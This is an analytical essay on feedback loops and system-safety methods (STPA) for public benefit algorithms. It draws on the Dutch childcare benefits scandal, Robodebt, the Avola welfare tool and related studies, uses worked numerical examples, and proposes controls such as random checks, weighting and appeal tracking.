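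PwC found that staff similarly confused two legal terms. One referred to people who had claimed money they were not entitled to, deliberately or through gross negligence, for example by using false documents. The other referred to people who were to blame for letting a debt build up, for example by not answering letters. As a result, someone who had ignored a letter could be treated like someone who had forged a document.

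### One family's path through the loop

The case of an invented family shows how these mechanisms could combine. Each step follows a practice that PwC found, except the rule on full repayment, which Enbergs describes.

The parents receive €12,000 a year in childcare benefit. They forget to report a pay rise, so they get €500 too much. An employee elsewhere in the tax authority notices and alerts the fraud desk. Staff register the parents in FSV, tick "1x1" and put them on the monitoring list the same day.

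Investigators conclude that the parents received the benefit "unlawfully". This means only that the amount differed from what the family was entitled to, whether or not the parents meant to cheat. But the authority may reclaim the entire benefit in such cases, so it demands €12,000 instead of €500.

The standard payment plan spreads the debt over 24 months, at €500 a month. The parents can afford only €60. Under a personal plan they would pay €1,440 in total, and the authority would then stop collecting, although it could still deduct money from their benefits for another three years. The debt collectors see the "1x1" mark and refuse them a personal plan. The parents fall behind, and the authority blames them and demands the whole remaining debt at once.

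A year later, one parent changes jobs and reports new working hours. Since the family is on the monitoring list, an official reviews the change by hand and asks for evidence. One invoice is missing, so the official alerts the fraud desk. The staff there look up the family in FSV, find the earlier entry and decide that the new signal is worth investigating. They register the family again, and the loop is complete:

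FSV entry → (+) time on the monitoring list → (+) manual checks → (+) errors found → (+) new FSV entries

Like the loop in the UK visa system, this one can form without a model that learns from data, as long as some people are checked more closely than others.

### Testing the claim of a runaway loop

The evidence that the list led to more scrutiny is strong. Every application or change from a listed person went to manual review, and 3,849 people waited more than 30 days for a decision, including 308 who waited over a year. People also had no reliable way to get off the list. PwC estimates that staff found about 1,200 of the 9,084 people fully entitled to their benefits, but that about 400 of these remained under monitoring.

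The claim that list data trained the risk models has much weaker support. Enbergs and colleagues cite PwC for the average of 4.8 years but give no source for this claim, and PwC does not mention such training. PwC also describes the list differently from their 2025 paper, in which risk models flagged the signals of listed people. In PwC's account, the list triggered the manual review by itself.

PwC adds that, as far as it could tell, FSV did not feed the risk-scoring model and the model did not add people to FSV. The list was separate from FSV, so this does not disprove the claim. The finance ministry's data protection assessment, *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling*, shows that staff trained, tested and updated the model, and that a supervision team handled the cases it selected. Retraining could therefore have created a feedback loop, but the assessment does not establish that the training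 data came from the list.

The government letter with the figures for the model also suggests that any link with FSV was limited. Only a small percentage of the applications the model selected had an FSV entry, and the government did not know whether the reviews had led to those entries.

The model could still have had its own feedback loop. Staff reduced the benefit in over two-thirds of the cases the model selected and raised it in nearly 6,000. These results are selective labels, because errors in applications it did not select mostly stayed hidden. The high rate of corrections might mean that the model was good at finding errors, or that errors were common in all applications. Checking a random sample of applications could have shown which explanation was right.

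There is better evidence for the loop through staff. PwC reports that officials could consult FSV when deciding whether a new signal was worth investigating, so an earlier entry could lead to another. It also found that 11% of the people in its study were added to FSV after an earlier investigation within the tax authority, which shows that a check could lead to an entry. Both links suggest a reinforcing loop, but neither Enbergs and colleagues nor PwC measured how strong it was.

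PwC started with 15,917 signals for the 9,084 people, or about 1.75 each. Staff often recorded the same case again for each year it covered, so the number of entries also does not show whether one entry led to the next.

Researchers could get a better estimate from the 1,200 people whom staff found entitled to their benefits. About 400 stayed under monitoring and 800 did not. If 30% of the monitored group and 10% of the others were later registered for a new reason, the list might account for much of the difference. The comparison would not be perfect, because staff may have kept monitoring the people they still distrusted.

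PwC's files also point to two loops that are not among the three mechanisms. One goes through debt. A family that misses instalments may have to repay everything at once, which makes it harder still to pay:

debt due now → (+) missed payments → (+) debt due now

The other begins when someone asks for a payment plan or debt settlement. About 14% of the people in the study were in FSV because they had made such a request and the debt collectors had asked the benefits division whether the applicant was to blame for the debts. Staff could then tick "1x1", which the collectors might take as proof of fraud. Someone could therefore lose the chance of a payment plan because they had applied for one. PwC does not report how often this happened.

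"Runaway" is therefore too strong a description. There were several reinforcing links and very little to counteract them, but no one has shown that these links made the number of checks or registrations keep growing. PwC concludes that FSV contributed to the problems, but that their root cause was the authority's inconsistent way of working. It found dozens of routes through the process for cases that were basically the same. In 68% of the cases where staff decided that a benefit was unlawful, they left no report explaining why. Many of the existing reports had revised the first judgement in the person's favour, so people whose cases had no report may have repaid too much.

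### The loop and the reclaim rule

The loop affected how often a family risked a repayment demand, and the full-repayment rule affected the size of that demand. Suppose each family receives €12,000 a year for five years and has a 20% chance each year of being overpaid by €500. The authority checks most families in only one of those years but checks families on the monitoring list every year. The table gives the average amount it would demand from each family.

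| | Repay only the error | Repay the whole year's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One check in five years | €100 | €2,400 |
| A check every year | €500 | €12,000 |

Here the extra checks multiply the harm by 5 and the rule multiplies it by 24. Of the €12,000 in harm, removing the extra checks alone would save €9,600, and removing the rule alone would save €11,500. These savings add up to more than €12,000 because each factor makes the other worse, so no fixed share of the harm can be attributed to the loop.

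The real number of extra checks is unknown, but the rule was probably the main reason the debts were so large. It could ruin a family after a single check. If repayment had been limited to the actual error, the same loop would mostly have caused delays, paperwork and small debts. These would still have been harmful, particularly to families who had to wait months for money they needed for childcare.

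The rule has only a minor place in the hazard analysis, where Enbergs treats it as an outside condition, like the housing shortage in the tenant-screening example. This is reasonable if the analysis is for the people who run the software. But the rule was based on the law and on rulings by the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, and the court later changed its interpretation. An analysis for the government or parliament could have included the rule as a control action and set a constraint on it, such as "the authority must not demand more than the amount it overpaid".

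Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a benefits system can cause harm on a huge scale without any learning loop. From 2015 to 2019, the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only the total for the year, so the scheme divided it by 26. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while receiving A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Averaging would put their income at A$1,000 in every fortnight. If that was too much to qualify for benefits, they would get a false debt of A$6,500 for the 13 fortnights they were out of work.

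Hundreds of thousands of people received unlawful debts and largely had to prove the calculation wrong themselves. The formula did not learn from earlier decisions, and a debt did not change the income in a person's tax records. The scheme still had unequal effects, because averaging income is accurate for people with steady wages but not for those with irregular work. An audit that looked only for feedback loops would have missed this problem. In STAMP's terms, the process model was wrong from the start, and the government had removed much of the feedback that could have corrected it.

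### Nationality and income

The clearest official finding on unequal treatment concerns the risk-scoring model. According to the Eerste Kamer report, the Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The benefits division stopped using it that month because the model did not comply with data protection law. A parliamentary inquiry published by the Tweede Kamer examined the model and FSV as separate cases, and also concluded that structural flaws in risk-based supervision had led to unequal treatment.

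These findings establish discrimination, but they do not show that a feedback loop made it worse. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 families, and 20% of the families in each group have an error in their application. If a model that uses nationality selects 100 families from one group and 50 from the other for checks, staff will find about 20 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. This gap exists from the first round, and a loop would widen it if those errors led to FSV entries and the entries led to more checks. To find out whether this happened, researchers would need to follow registrations over time for each nationality. PwC broke down its results by type of benefit and source of the signal, but not by nationality or income. It found that about 6% of the people had sensitive information in their FSV entries, such as their ethnicity, medical details or criminal history.

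Parliament also had trouble finding out how the model treated different groups. The government did not publish the model until November 2021, 16 months after the benefits division had stopped using it. Even then, parliament had to ask which factors the model had used and how much weight each had, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Parliament is one of the highest controllers in a control structure, but it got this feedback too late to act on it.

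Income could affect the outcome even if the model ignored it. Families with lower incomes receive more childcare benefit, so a rule that reclaims all of it takes more from them. Suppose two families are each overpaid by €500, but the poorer one receives €12,000 a year and the better-off one receives €4,000. The poorer family has to repay three times as much for the same mistake. It is also more likely to need a payment plan based on what it can afford, so it has more to lose if a debt collector misreads the "1x1" mark.

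## Analysing a tool already in use: access, boundaries and disputed harms

Most people who want to check a public decision tool did not build it and cannot inspect how it works. In the childcare benefits scandal, even members of parliament had to ask the government which factors the risk-scoring model used. An outside analyst can still use STPA, but first has to reconstruct the control structure from published documents and people who each know part of it. The analyst must also decide where the system ends and whose definition of harm to use, and both decisions are harder for a welfare system than for an aircraft.

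### Mapping Avola from the outside

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* examines Avola, software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. It is a business rule engine, which applies rules that people have written down, in this case the laws on eligibility, and does not learn from data. An outside contractor developed Avola, legal experts check the rules, and a caseworker makes the final decision.

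The researchers started from the city's algorithm register, which described 18 tools in use and two retired ones. The entry on Avola named its data sources, the laws it applies and the ways to complain. It also confirmed that the city had assessed Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but it did not give the results. The study then had five stages:

1. The researchers interviewed four members of the city's staff. Three worked on the governance of algorithms, and the fourth managed Avola's development and maintenance.
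2. They drafted a map of the control structure from the register, the interviews and internal documents.
3. They discussed the register with two researchers from the municipal ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the city, and with two people from civil society organisations.
4. Six of these eight participants corrected the draft map in two three-hour workshops, first alone and then in groups. A worksheet asked them what was missing and what they had to assume.
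5. The researchers merged the six corrected maps into one and carried out the STPA.

City staff added the politicians who commission tools like Avola and rely on the risk assessments when deciding whether to approve a tool. The civil society participants added complaint routes missing from the register, such as the data protection authority or a civil court. They also asked whether the risk assessments still applied to the version of Avola in use. The ombudsman's staff added the least, mainly counsellors and youth organisations that people might turn to for help.

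No caseworkers, developers or benefit claimants took part, so the map contains no first-hand account of how caseworkers use Avola's advice. The researchers left out developers because the study was mainly about the register, and they chose organisations that act on behalf of citizens instead of citizens themselves.

### Four safeguards that could fail

The STPA produced four loss scenarios, and each begins where the safeguard in the previous one has failed.

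In the first, a claimant's record is out of date, so Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts and recommends a refusal. The caseworker is supposed to catch such mistakes, but may trust Avola because it seems to just apply the law. Disagreeing may also take more work, since quality-assurance staff check whether departures from Avola's advice are justified. Officers using the UK visa tool had a similar incentive to agree with it.

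A claimant's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may correct that one decision without telling anyone who could correct the tool. The city sends incident reports to the contractor, but the participants could not tell whether these covered wrong decisions or only technical faults. The city's fundamental rights assessment noted that nobody tracked error rates.

In the third, the claimant goes to the ombudsman, who wants to know how the contractor turned the law into rules. The assessment mentions pre-launch "legal tests" but does not describe them, so the ombudsman cannot judge whether they were adequate.

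In the fourth, the ombudsman or a civil society organisation considers going to court. They would need evidence that Avola makes mistakes, but the city never recorded error rates, so even a freedom of information request could not produce them.

The second scenario matters most for feedback loops because it concerns a balancing loop that should keep errors down:

wrong decisions → (+) complaints → (+) corrections to the rules → (−) wrong decisions

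If nobody pools the complaints, they don't lead to corrections. Suppose one of Avola's rules wrongly counts a certain grant as income, causing 60 people a year to lose their benefits. If one in ten complains, and the six complaints go to six different caseworkers, each caseworker sees a single odd case. Anyone who read all six together would notice that they involved the same grant. This harm can continue year after year without a reinforcing loop, and if most people with that grant belong to one group, the error also creates a lasting gap between that group and others.

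When asked which error metrics the city used, the staff who completed the rights assessment wrote that errors happen but "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city could estimate the error rate by having legal experts recheck a random sample of decisions. If they rechecked 300 and found no mistakes, the error rate would very probably be below 1%. In a city that made 5,000 decisions a year, that could still mean up to 50 wrong ones. An interview with one of the city's staff suggested that the assessment was thin because the city lacked the expertise or resources to do it well. The contractor may also have tested Avola thoroughly without the city recording the results.

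The scenarios describe what could happen. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and they observed no wrongful refusals. The gaps in the documents are firmer findings, but identifying the most important one, the missing error rates, depended on the city's willingness to share its rights assessment. One interview question also quotes an admission in the assessment that the city lacked proper tools for evaluating and auditing the algorithm when it decided to use it. An analyst with only the register would have known only that an assessment existed, and might have found that reassuring.

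Registers may still be useful inside an organisation, because compiling one makes staff list their tools and consider the risks. The benefit to the public is less clear. Auditors in Rotterdam found it unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform.

### Where the system ends

The Avola analysis focused on one tool in one city, but benefit agencies constantly exchange data. In an interview with TU Delft, Dobbe describes a study of the Wajong, a Dutch disability benefit for young people. Claimants were especially at risk when one organisation, such as the tax authority, changed its software without checking how the change would affect benefits paid by other organisations.

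Suppose the tax authority starts recording holiday pay in the month people earn it instead of the month they receive it. A benefits agency that uses the same income records might then conclude that a claimant earned too much in several months and reduce their benefit. Both programs would be working as designed. An analyst who drew the boundary around only one organisation would probably miss the problem, because the cause and the harm are in different organisations.

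Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, drew a much wider boundary. They studied two national agencies: UWV, which handles unemployment and disability benefits, and SVB, which pays state pensions and child benefit. Their maps also covered the ministries and supervisors above the agencies and SUWInet, a network that public bodies use to share data.

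They began with an actor analysis, a method from policy studies for problems that no single organisation can solve. Segeren (2024), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain*, the thesis behind the paper, sets out six steps. The analyst states the problem, lists the people and organisations involved, and charts the formal relations between them. The analyst then compares their interests, aims and resources, works out who has the power and motivation to act, and revises the original problem statement.

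The analysis showed that the new national coordinator for algorithm supervision was very interested in the problem but had no formal powers at the time. Segeren did the research as an intern at the data protection authority, which houses the coordinator. The lack of powers is easy to verify, but the thesis's recommendation to give supervisors sufficient means would be more persuasive from someone without that connection.

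Segeren and colleagues also found four "double binds", or pairs of conflicting demands on the agencies. The agencies have to use algorithms but keep them under control, be careful but efficient, serve claimants but police them for fraud, and tailor decisions to individuals but treat everyone equally. The political emphasis in the early 2010s was on efficiency and fraud. The childcare benefits scandal shifted it towards care for citizens, and efficiency has recently returned to favour. A tool that seemed acceptable under one government could therefore seem harmful under the next, even if its code had not changed.

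The researchers then used STPA to link three broad hazards to six losses.

| Hazard | Losses it could cause |
|---|---|
| An algorithm uses flawed logic. | Wrong benefit decisions; unfair or excessive investigations and penalties; inefficient help |
| An algorithm uses flawed information. | Benefits going to people who are not entitled to them; wrong benefit decisions; unfair or excessive investigations and penalties |
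| Citizens misunderstand the role of algorithms. | Benefits going to people who are not entitled to them; people not claiming what they are entitled to; people being unable to exercise their rights |

The third hazard can also deprive supervisors of feedback. People who do not know that an algorithm affected their case cannot mention it when they complain, so the ombudsman or another supervisor may never learn that it played a part.

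The detailed maps of the two agencies revealed a possible reinforcing loop at SVB, which was developing a risk scan to look for misuse of state pensions. The scan would learn from cases in which staff had found misuse. Segeren warns that this could create a runaway loop, as police records can when software uses them to send officers back to the same places. UWV's scans did not learn in this way, and they supplied only 70% of the cases sent to investigators. The other 30% were chosen at random. Investigators could not tell which were which, so the scan was less likely to influence their judgement. The random cases also showed how much misuse there was among people the scan had not selected. SVB planned to add random cases too.

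None of the six losses is a widening gap between groups. Preventing discrimination appears only later, in the thesis's list of safety constraints. These require, for example, that agencies limit bias, maintain data quality and give people information they can understand. Unlike the requirements in the tenant-screening example, these constraints are too vague to check. An auditor could not test "maintain data quality" without knowing which data it covers and how accurate the data must be.

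Segeren and colleagues left specific constraints out of scope, partly because they were hard to formulate for such a varied system and such a broad analysis. For example, software grants most state pensions automatically, while a trained employee uses a different program to judge how far a disability limits someone's ability to work, so one limit on errors would hardly suit both. A narrower analysis could set a limit for each, but it might miss problems that start in another organisation's data.

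Even an analysis with a wide boundary can be incomplete. Segeren's thesis left out the courts, internal complaints procedures and auditing, although complaints were central to the Avola study. Where documents were missing, Segeren had to assume how parts of the agencies worked, particularly at SVB.

### Who decides what counts as harm

In aviation, everyone agrees that a crash is a loss, even if airlines and regulators disagree about how much to spend on preventing one. Segeren and colleagues point out that welfare has no such consensus, because what counts as safe is politically disputed. The main objection to using system safety here is that analysts could present a political choice as an engineering requirement.

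Suppose an agency pays benefits to 10,000 people, of whom 200 have made dishonest claims. It can set its fraud-detection tool in two ways.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 1,000 | 300 |
| Dishonest claims found | 150 | 90 |
| Dishonest claims missed | 50 | 110 |
| Honest people investigated | 850 | 210 |

The strict setting finds 60 more dishonest claims but puts 640 more honest people through an investigation, or about 11 for each extra claim found. Segeren and colleagues list both undetected fraud and unfair investigations as losses, but STPA cannot determine how much of one is worth accepting to avoid the other. Only the strict setting would count as safe if the agency adopted the constraint "the system must not miss more than 50 dishonest claims", and only the lenient one would if it adopted "the system must not investigate more than 250 honest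 people". Either constraint would look technical in a report, although choosing one means deciding which loss to accept more of.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) makes a broader version of this argument. Different groups of AI researchers concentrate on accidents, inequality or human extinction because their fields have different histories. The tools they use to analyse risk reflect those histories, and using them is itself a way of intervening in society.

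One reply is that STPA at least makes the choice visible. Analysts have to write down the losses first, so a claimants' organisation can see that "unfair investigations" is missing and object. If the agency simply chose a cut-off score for its tool, it would make the same choice, and people would be much less likely to notice. This answers the charge of concealment well, but publishing a list of losses does not give claimants any power to change it.

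Another reply is to include outsiders in the analysis. In the Avola study, outsiders improved the map and raised questions that city staff had not. Because STPA is complicated, the researchers asked them to work only on the control structure, then used their comments to complete the other steps. The study shows that outsiders can help find missing safeguards, but it did not test whether people who disagree about welfare could agree on a list of losses.

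A third reply is actor analysis, which records what each organisation values and how much power it has. According to Segeren's thesis, STPA ranks safety above all other values, while actor analysis leaves the ranking to the people involved. However, the thesis did not explicitly carry the double binds over into its STPA, so combining the two methods has not yet been shown to resolve a dispute about harm.

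Analysts could repeat the STPA with each side's list of losses and compare the resulting constraints. A ministry worried about fraud and a council representing claimants would probably both want an agency to know how often its decisions are wrong. They would disagree about whether to use the strict or lenient setting, which elected politicians could then decide openly. The objection is therefore strongest when a constraint reduces one group's losses by increasing another's, and much weaker when the problem is a missing error rate or a complaint that reaches nobody who can act on it.

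Two of the ombudsman's staff had a different doubt about the Avola map, and agreement on the losses would not resolve it. One noted that the only human connection on the map was the contact between citizen and caseworker. The other said that their office works from the human interest and that system mapping was "a completely different way of thinking". The researchers accept that such maps are unlikely to address the concerns of the people affected.

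These are the views of two people, but the childcare benefits scandal also suggests that a map is not enough. A map could show that debt collectors saw the "1x1" mark, but PwC had to read individual files to learn what happened to the families who had that mark. Analysts who both map the system and read case files can learn how a decision reached someone and how it affected them.

### What a specification leaves out

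Every map or specification leaves things out, and some omissions cause harm. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that computer scientists' habit of simplifying problems and dividing them into modules can make technical fixes for unfairness ineffective or even dangerous. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, developed a method for finding misabstractions, which are simplified descriptions that cause problems in use because they omit critical context.

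They applied the method to a public tender in which UWV invited companies to build software that matches jobseekers with vacancies. The tender had 17 documents, six of which described what the system should do. The researchers looked for omissions at four levels: the algorithm, its daily operation, the organisation around it, and the laws and norms that govern it.

| Level | What the tender omits | What could happen |
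|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A standard for the quality of matches, overall or for different groups | The system works worse for some groups and nobody notices. |
| Operation | Whether caseworkers can see why the system suggested a match | Caseworkers cannot recognise patterns of discrimination. |
| Organisation | A way for jobseekers to complain about the system | Jobseekers miss suitable jobs and cannot get the problem fixed. |
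| Laws and norms | Any reference to anti-discrimination law | The supplier does not plan for how to detect or correct bias. |

For each omission, the analyst identifies the level involved, the missing context, the resulting mismatch, the limitation this creates and its consequence. In the case of complaints, the level is the organisation, and the missing context is that jobseekers may need to challenge how the system treats them. UWV may already have a complaints department, but the tender does not require the supplier to connect the software to it. Complaints staff may therefore not understand the system well enough to help, and poor recommendations could keep depriving jobseekers of opportunities.

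Omissions at different levels can also reinforce each other. The tender lets caseworkers send the supplier feedback about matches, but they may not know enough about how the system works to say anything useful. If they stay silent, the supplier may assume the matches are good. As with Avola, the people who could correct the system would not get the information they need.

The tender covered privacy and security in detail, so its writers had considered at least some legal risks. De Troya and colleagues conclude that whoever writes a specification can impose their own priorities on a system, even without meaning to.

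An omission from a tender is weak evidence about what an organisation does. UWV has to obey anti-discrimination law whether or not the tender mentions it, and it may have planned to agree quality standards with the supplier later. The system had not been built, so the researchers could not check their predictions against real harms. Dobbe co-authored this study, the Avola study and the benefit-agency study, so the three do not provide independent support for one another. The method's main advantage is that an outsider can spot a missing requirement in a tender, which is often public, and raise it before anyone has written the software.

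### Time, incentives and help from language models

In 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 people at six companies whether they could use methods like these, and reported the answers in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. All 30 worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers spent about five minutes introducing each of two methods, STPA and FMEA (the older method, which starts from possible failures), and another ten discussing it.

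The participants thought both methods would bring structure to work that was often improvised. They liked that STPA starts from stakeholders and losses and covers how a model interacts with people and other systems. But they found it hard to decide where to set a system's boundaries. One researcher said it was difficult even to get colleagues to write down a model of the whole system.

The main obstacles they described came mostly from how companies work, rather than from the methods. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a risk analysis can delay a launch. Some ethics reviews were voluntary, and the people who found a problem did not always have the authority to fix it. Bringing in outside experts took time and money. One product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" to do this work. Several participants wanted concrete evidence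 that STPA worked before investing in it, which is reasonable given how few studies have compared it with other methods on decision tools.

These were first impressions from people who had never used STPA for this purpose, most of whom worked for large technology companies in North America. Rismani and colleagues also note that neither method can determine whether a technology is good for society. For example, an analyst could use STPA to slightly improve the safety of software that guesses people's gender without settling whether anyone should automate such judgements.

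The interviews excluded people who worked for public bodies, where the pressures are somewhat different. The Dutch city lacked the capacity to involve citizens and civil society organisations in its rights assessment, even though it had no product to launch. Segeren and colleagues, citing Delfos and colleagues' (2024) empirical study of public-sector machine learning among other work, note that relying safely on automation in public administration creates many new tasks and responsibilities. An agency that buys software to save staff time may therefore have to use some of the time saved to supervise it.

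Language models could reduce the work involved. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* tested this by using GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since overtaken, to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. With the model's help, the researchers identified 20 stakeholders and 145 losses. The model then went through all the losses in a few minutes, at a cost of less than $2. The analysis produced 1,159 hazards, which the researchers merged into 50 with the model's help. The model also suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard. The researchers said they would not otherwise have thought of some of the results, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

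The paper argues for the approach and illustrates it with one example, so it does not show that a model finds more real hazards than an experienced analyst. Some of the 50 hazards were missing features rather than dangerous states, such as the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring performance. The researchers warn that developers might rely on the model too much or analyse hazards only superficially. They also found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they explored safeguards for only three of the 50.

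When hazard lists are easy to produce, it also matters more who selects from them. Someone has to decide which of the 1,159 hazards are duplicates and which of the remaining 50 deserve attention. If the developer does this alone, they could drop a loss that matters mainly to claimants, even if the model had included it.

More capable models may produce better lists, but they cannot discover facts that an organisation has not recorded or shared. A model could easily suggest that a city might not pool its complaints about a benefits tool. To find out whether this was true of Avola, someone would still have to ask the caseworkers who receive the complaints.

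## Controls that break or weaken a loop

Weakening a reinforcing loop, without cutting it completely, can be enough to stop it from widening a gap. In the simplest model, each round multiplies the gap by the loop's gain, which is the product of the strengths of its links. With a gain of 1.2, a gap of 10 points grows to 62 in ten rounds. A control that weakens one link by a tenth lowers the gain to 1.08, and the gap reaches only about 22 points. If another control weakens a different link by a tenth, the gain falls to 0.97 and the gap shrinks. Real links rarely multiply so neatly, but several modest controls may together be enough even if none would be alone.

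### Random checks and weighted records

A benefits agency can reserve some of its checks for randomly chosen claimants, as UWV does with 30% of its investigations. The tool doesn't influence who is chosen, so these claimants' records can reveal errors among people it would not have flagged.

The agency can also correct the rest of its records with inverse-probability weighting, which weights each record by one divided by the person's chance of being examined. For example, groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom have made an error. The agency examines 40% of group A and 10% of group B, choosing at random within each group.

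| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants with an error | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of examination | 40% | 10% |
| Errors found, on average | 40 | 10 |
| Weight of each record | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| Weighted number of errors | 100 | 100 |

A model that treated unexamined claimants as error-free would estimate an error rate of 4% in group A and 1% in group B. The weights correct both estimates to the true rate of 10%. A person with an error has a chance p of appearing in the records and counts as 1/p if they do, so on average they contribute p × 1/p = 1.

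The estimate is only right on average, and it becomes very unstable when p is small. If N people have an error, its standard deviation (its typical distance from the true number) is

√(N(1 − p)/p)

If there are 100 errors, the standard deviation of the agency's estimate is about 12 when each case has a 40% chance of being examined, 30 when the chance is 10%, and 99 when it is 1%. At 1%, the agency finds one error on average and multiplies the number it finds by 100. It has a 37% chance of finding none and estimating zero, and a 26% chance of finding at least two and estimating 200 or more.

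Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a cap of 20, the agency would estimate 20 errors on average instead of 100, so it would underestimate errors most in the group it examined least. Giving everyone at least a 5% chance of a check is better, because no weight then exceeds 20. If some people have no chance of being checked, weighting cannot make up for their missing records.

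Most tools do not choose people at random within a group, so each person's weight has to reflect their own chance of being chosen. If an agency examines everyone who scores above 80 and a random 5% of the others, the high scorers get a weight of 1 and the others who are examined get 20, whichever group they belong to. Ensign and Friedler's filter for patrol records uses the same principle but discards some records instead of giving others more weight.

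Random checks find fewer errors than checks chosen by the tool. If the tool selects all 1,000 cases an agency checks each year, and 30% of them contain errors compared with 10% of random cases, moving 100 checks to random selection reduces the errors found from 300 to 280. About 90 of the 100 people checked at random will have no errors in their cases, compared with 70 of every 100 chosen by the tool. The agency can reduce the burden on them by starting with a light check of documents it already holds.

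The weights, like the filter for patrol records, do not correct for more thorough searches in one group. Weighting also cannot undo a loop that has changed people's lives, such as one where repayment demands have pushed families into debt.

### Where an entry came from and when it expires

Staff can mark each database entry with its origin: a random check, a tip from outside, a check that the tool prompted, or an earlier entry. The developer can then leave out entries that the tool prompted, or count errors per check instead of total errors. A family with two errors in 14 checks has more errors on file than a family with one error in two checks, but its error rate is lower, at 14% compared with 50%.

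Enbergs recommends a log of which model contributed to each decision and when, so that staff who discover a fault can find the people it affected. Adding such a log to old databases can be expensive, and nobody may know where the existing entries came from. This information can also be lost when an agency shares data. Enbergs therefore proposes that agencies have a way to limit the damage after passing a wrong classification to another organisation.

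Agencies can also limit how long someone remains under suspicion. In the childcare benefits scandal, people stayed on the monitoring list for years. An agency could instead remove people after a year unless staff had made a new entry about them. But if monitoring itself produces new entries, it can keep people on the list. With three checks a year and a 10% chance that each leads to an entry, 27% of people would stay for another year, and the average stay would be 1.4 years. If the chance were 50% per check, 88% would stay for another year, and the average stay would be eight years.

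An expiry date works much better if only evidence from outside the monitoring can extend it. The agency may then lose track of some people who repeatedly cheat, but it can limit this by keeping proven fraud on file longer than suspicion, provided that staff record the two separately. The "1x1" mark did not separate them, and debt collectors took possible fraud for proven fraud.

### Appeals as feedback signals

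A successful appeal helps one person, but it can also reveal a fault that affects many others. To find such faults, someone has to collect the results of appeals in one place, along with the reason for each mistake and the version of the tool involved. Nobody seemed to do this in the Avola study.

An agency can set a threshold for how many upheld appeals about a rule will trigger an investigation. If it normally upholds two a month, seven or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 200. This check takes little work once the agency records the reasons for appeals consistently.

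Appeals can also make inequality worse if some groups appeal more often. Suppose a tool makes 100 wrong decisions in each of two groups, and successful appeals overturn 20% of them in group A but only 5% in group B. The agency sees 20 mistakes in group A and 5 in group B. If it prioritises the rules that produce the most successful appeals, it will probably fix group A's problems first. The balancing loop then corrects more errors for the group that already finds it easier to complain.

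Rechecking a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed would reveal this difference. According to Enbergs, an agency has to test the assumption that its appeals process works, and staff should reassess a case from the beginning if they cannot reconstruct the original decision.

### Giving reviewers a real chance to disagree

A human reviewer can weaken a loop by correcting the tool's mistakes before they affect someone or enter the training data. However, a reviewer with 60 cases in a seven-hour day has only seven minutes for each. If a proper assessment takes 21 minutes, the agency needs three times as many reviewers, or it has to choose which decisions get a full review. Concentrating on refusals and penalties would protect the people with most to lose, but checking a small random sample of approvals would also help find cases the tool wrongly approved.

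Reviewers also need the original evidence, not just the score, and they need to be able to disagree with the tool without extra approval. Officers using the UK visa tool had to ask a manager before granting an application rated red, which gave them an incentive to refuse it. Requiring the same approval process whether reviewers agree or disagree with the tool would remove that incentive.

DLA Piper, a law firm, recommends that organisations record and analyse cases where reviewers override the tool, and use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training, and the models or rules. But a low override rate may mean either that the tool is accurate or that reviewers are approving everything.

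Made-up cases can help to distinguish these explanations. Enbergs suggests having a panel of experts agree on the answers, then putting the cases through both the software and the staff. If the tool gives bad advice in 20 such cases and reviewers correct only five, they provide little protection. Staff may recognise a test case and take more care over it, so the result could be too optimistic. Reviewers can also introduce their own biases, so the agency should compare their corrections across groups.

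### Watching the assumptions behind a tool

Controls can stop working while a tool is in use. A review that was thorough in the first year may become a formality if the number of cases doubles. Leveson and Thomas recommend assumption-based leading indicators, which are warning signs that a design's assumptions may no longer hold. These are meant to give an organisation time to act before harm occurs.

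Enbergs applies the idea to welfare and lists 17 assumptions. The table shows four of them, with invented warning signs and responses.

| Assumption | Possible warning sign | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The workload is normal. | Reviewers have more than 25 cases a day. | Stop sending them low-priority cases. |
| Staff can detect wrong classifications. | Random rechecks reveal many mistakes that reviewers missed. | Recheck recent decisions of the same kind. |
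| The training data are unbiased. | Weighted and unweighted error rates differ widely between groups. | Stop retraining and investigate. |
| Appeals work and limit harm. | People wait more than six weeks for a decision. | Pause debt collection during appeals. |

Organisations can manage the risk that an assumption fails in three ways. They can shape the system to keep the assumption true, for example by introducing a few features at a time so that staff understand each one. They can check the assumption continuously, at fixed intervals, or after events such as a software update. They can also hedge by preparing for it to fail.

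In Enbergs's hedging process, staff first supervise more closely the steps where a mistake could affect a citizen, such as debt collection. They then identify the cases the fault may have affected and mark them for extra care. If they cannot quickly restore the assumption, they roll the system back to a simpler version and use STPA to review it. In the childcare benefits system, a rollback could have meant switching off the "1x1" box and investigating only high-priority signals.

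A rollback would have reduced the authority's ability to find fraud. Rolling back software can also overload staff if the agency doesn't reduce the work it expects from them. Restoring an old model is not enough to undo a feedback loop, because the records, debts and refusals that the newer model caused will remain. The agency also has to correct those records and help the people affected, which is much easier if it has recorded where each entry came from.

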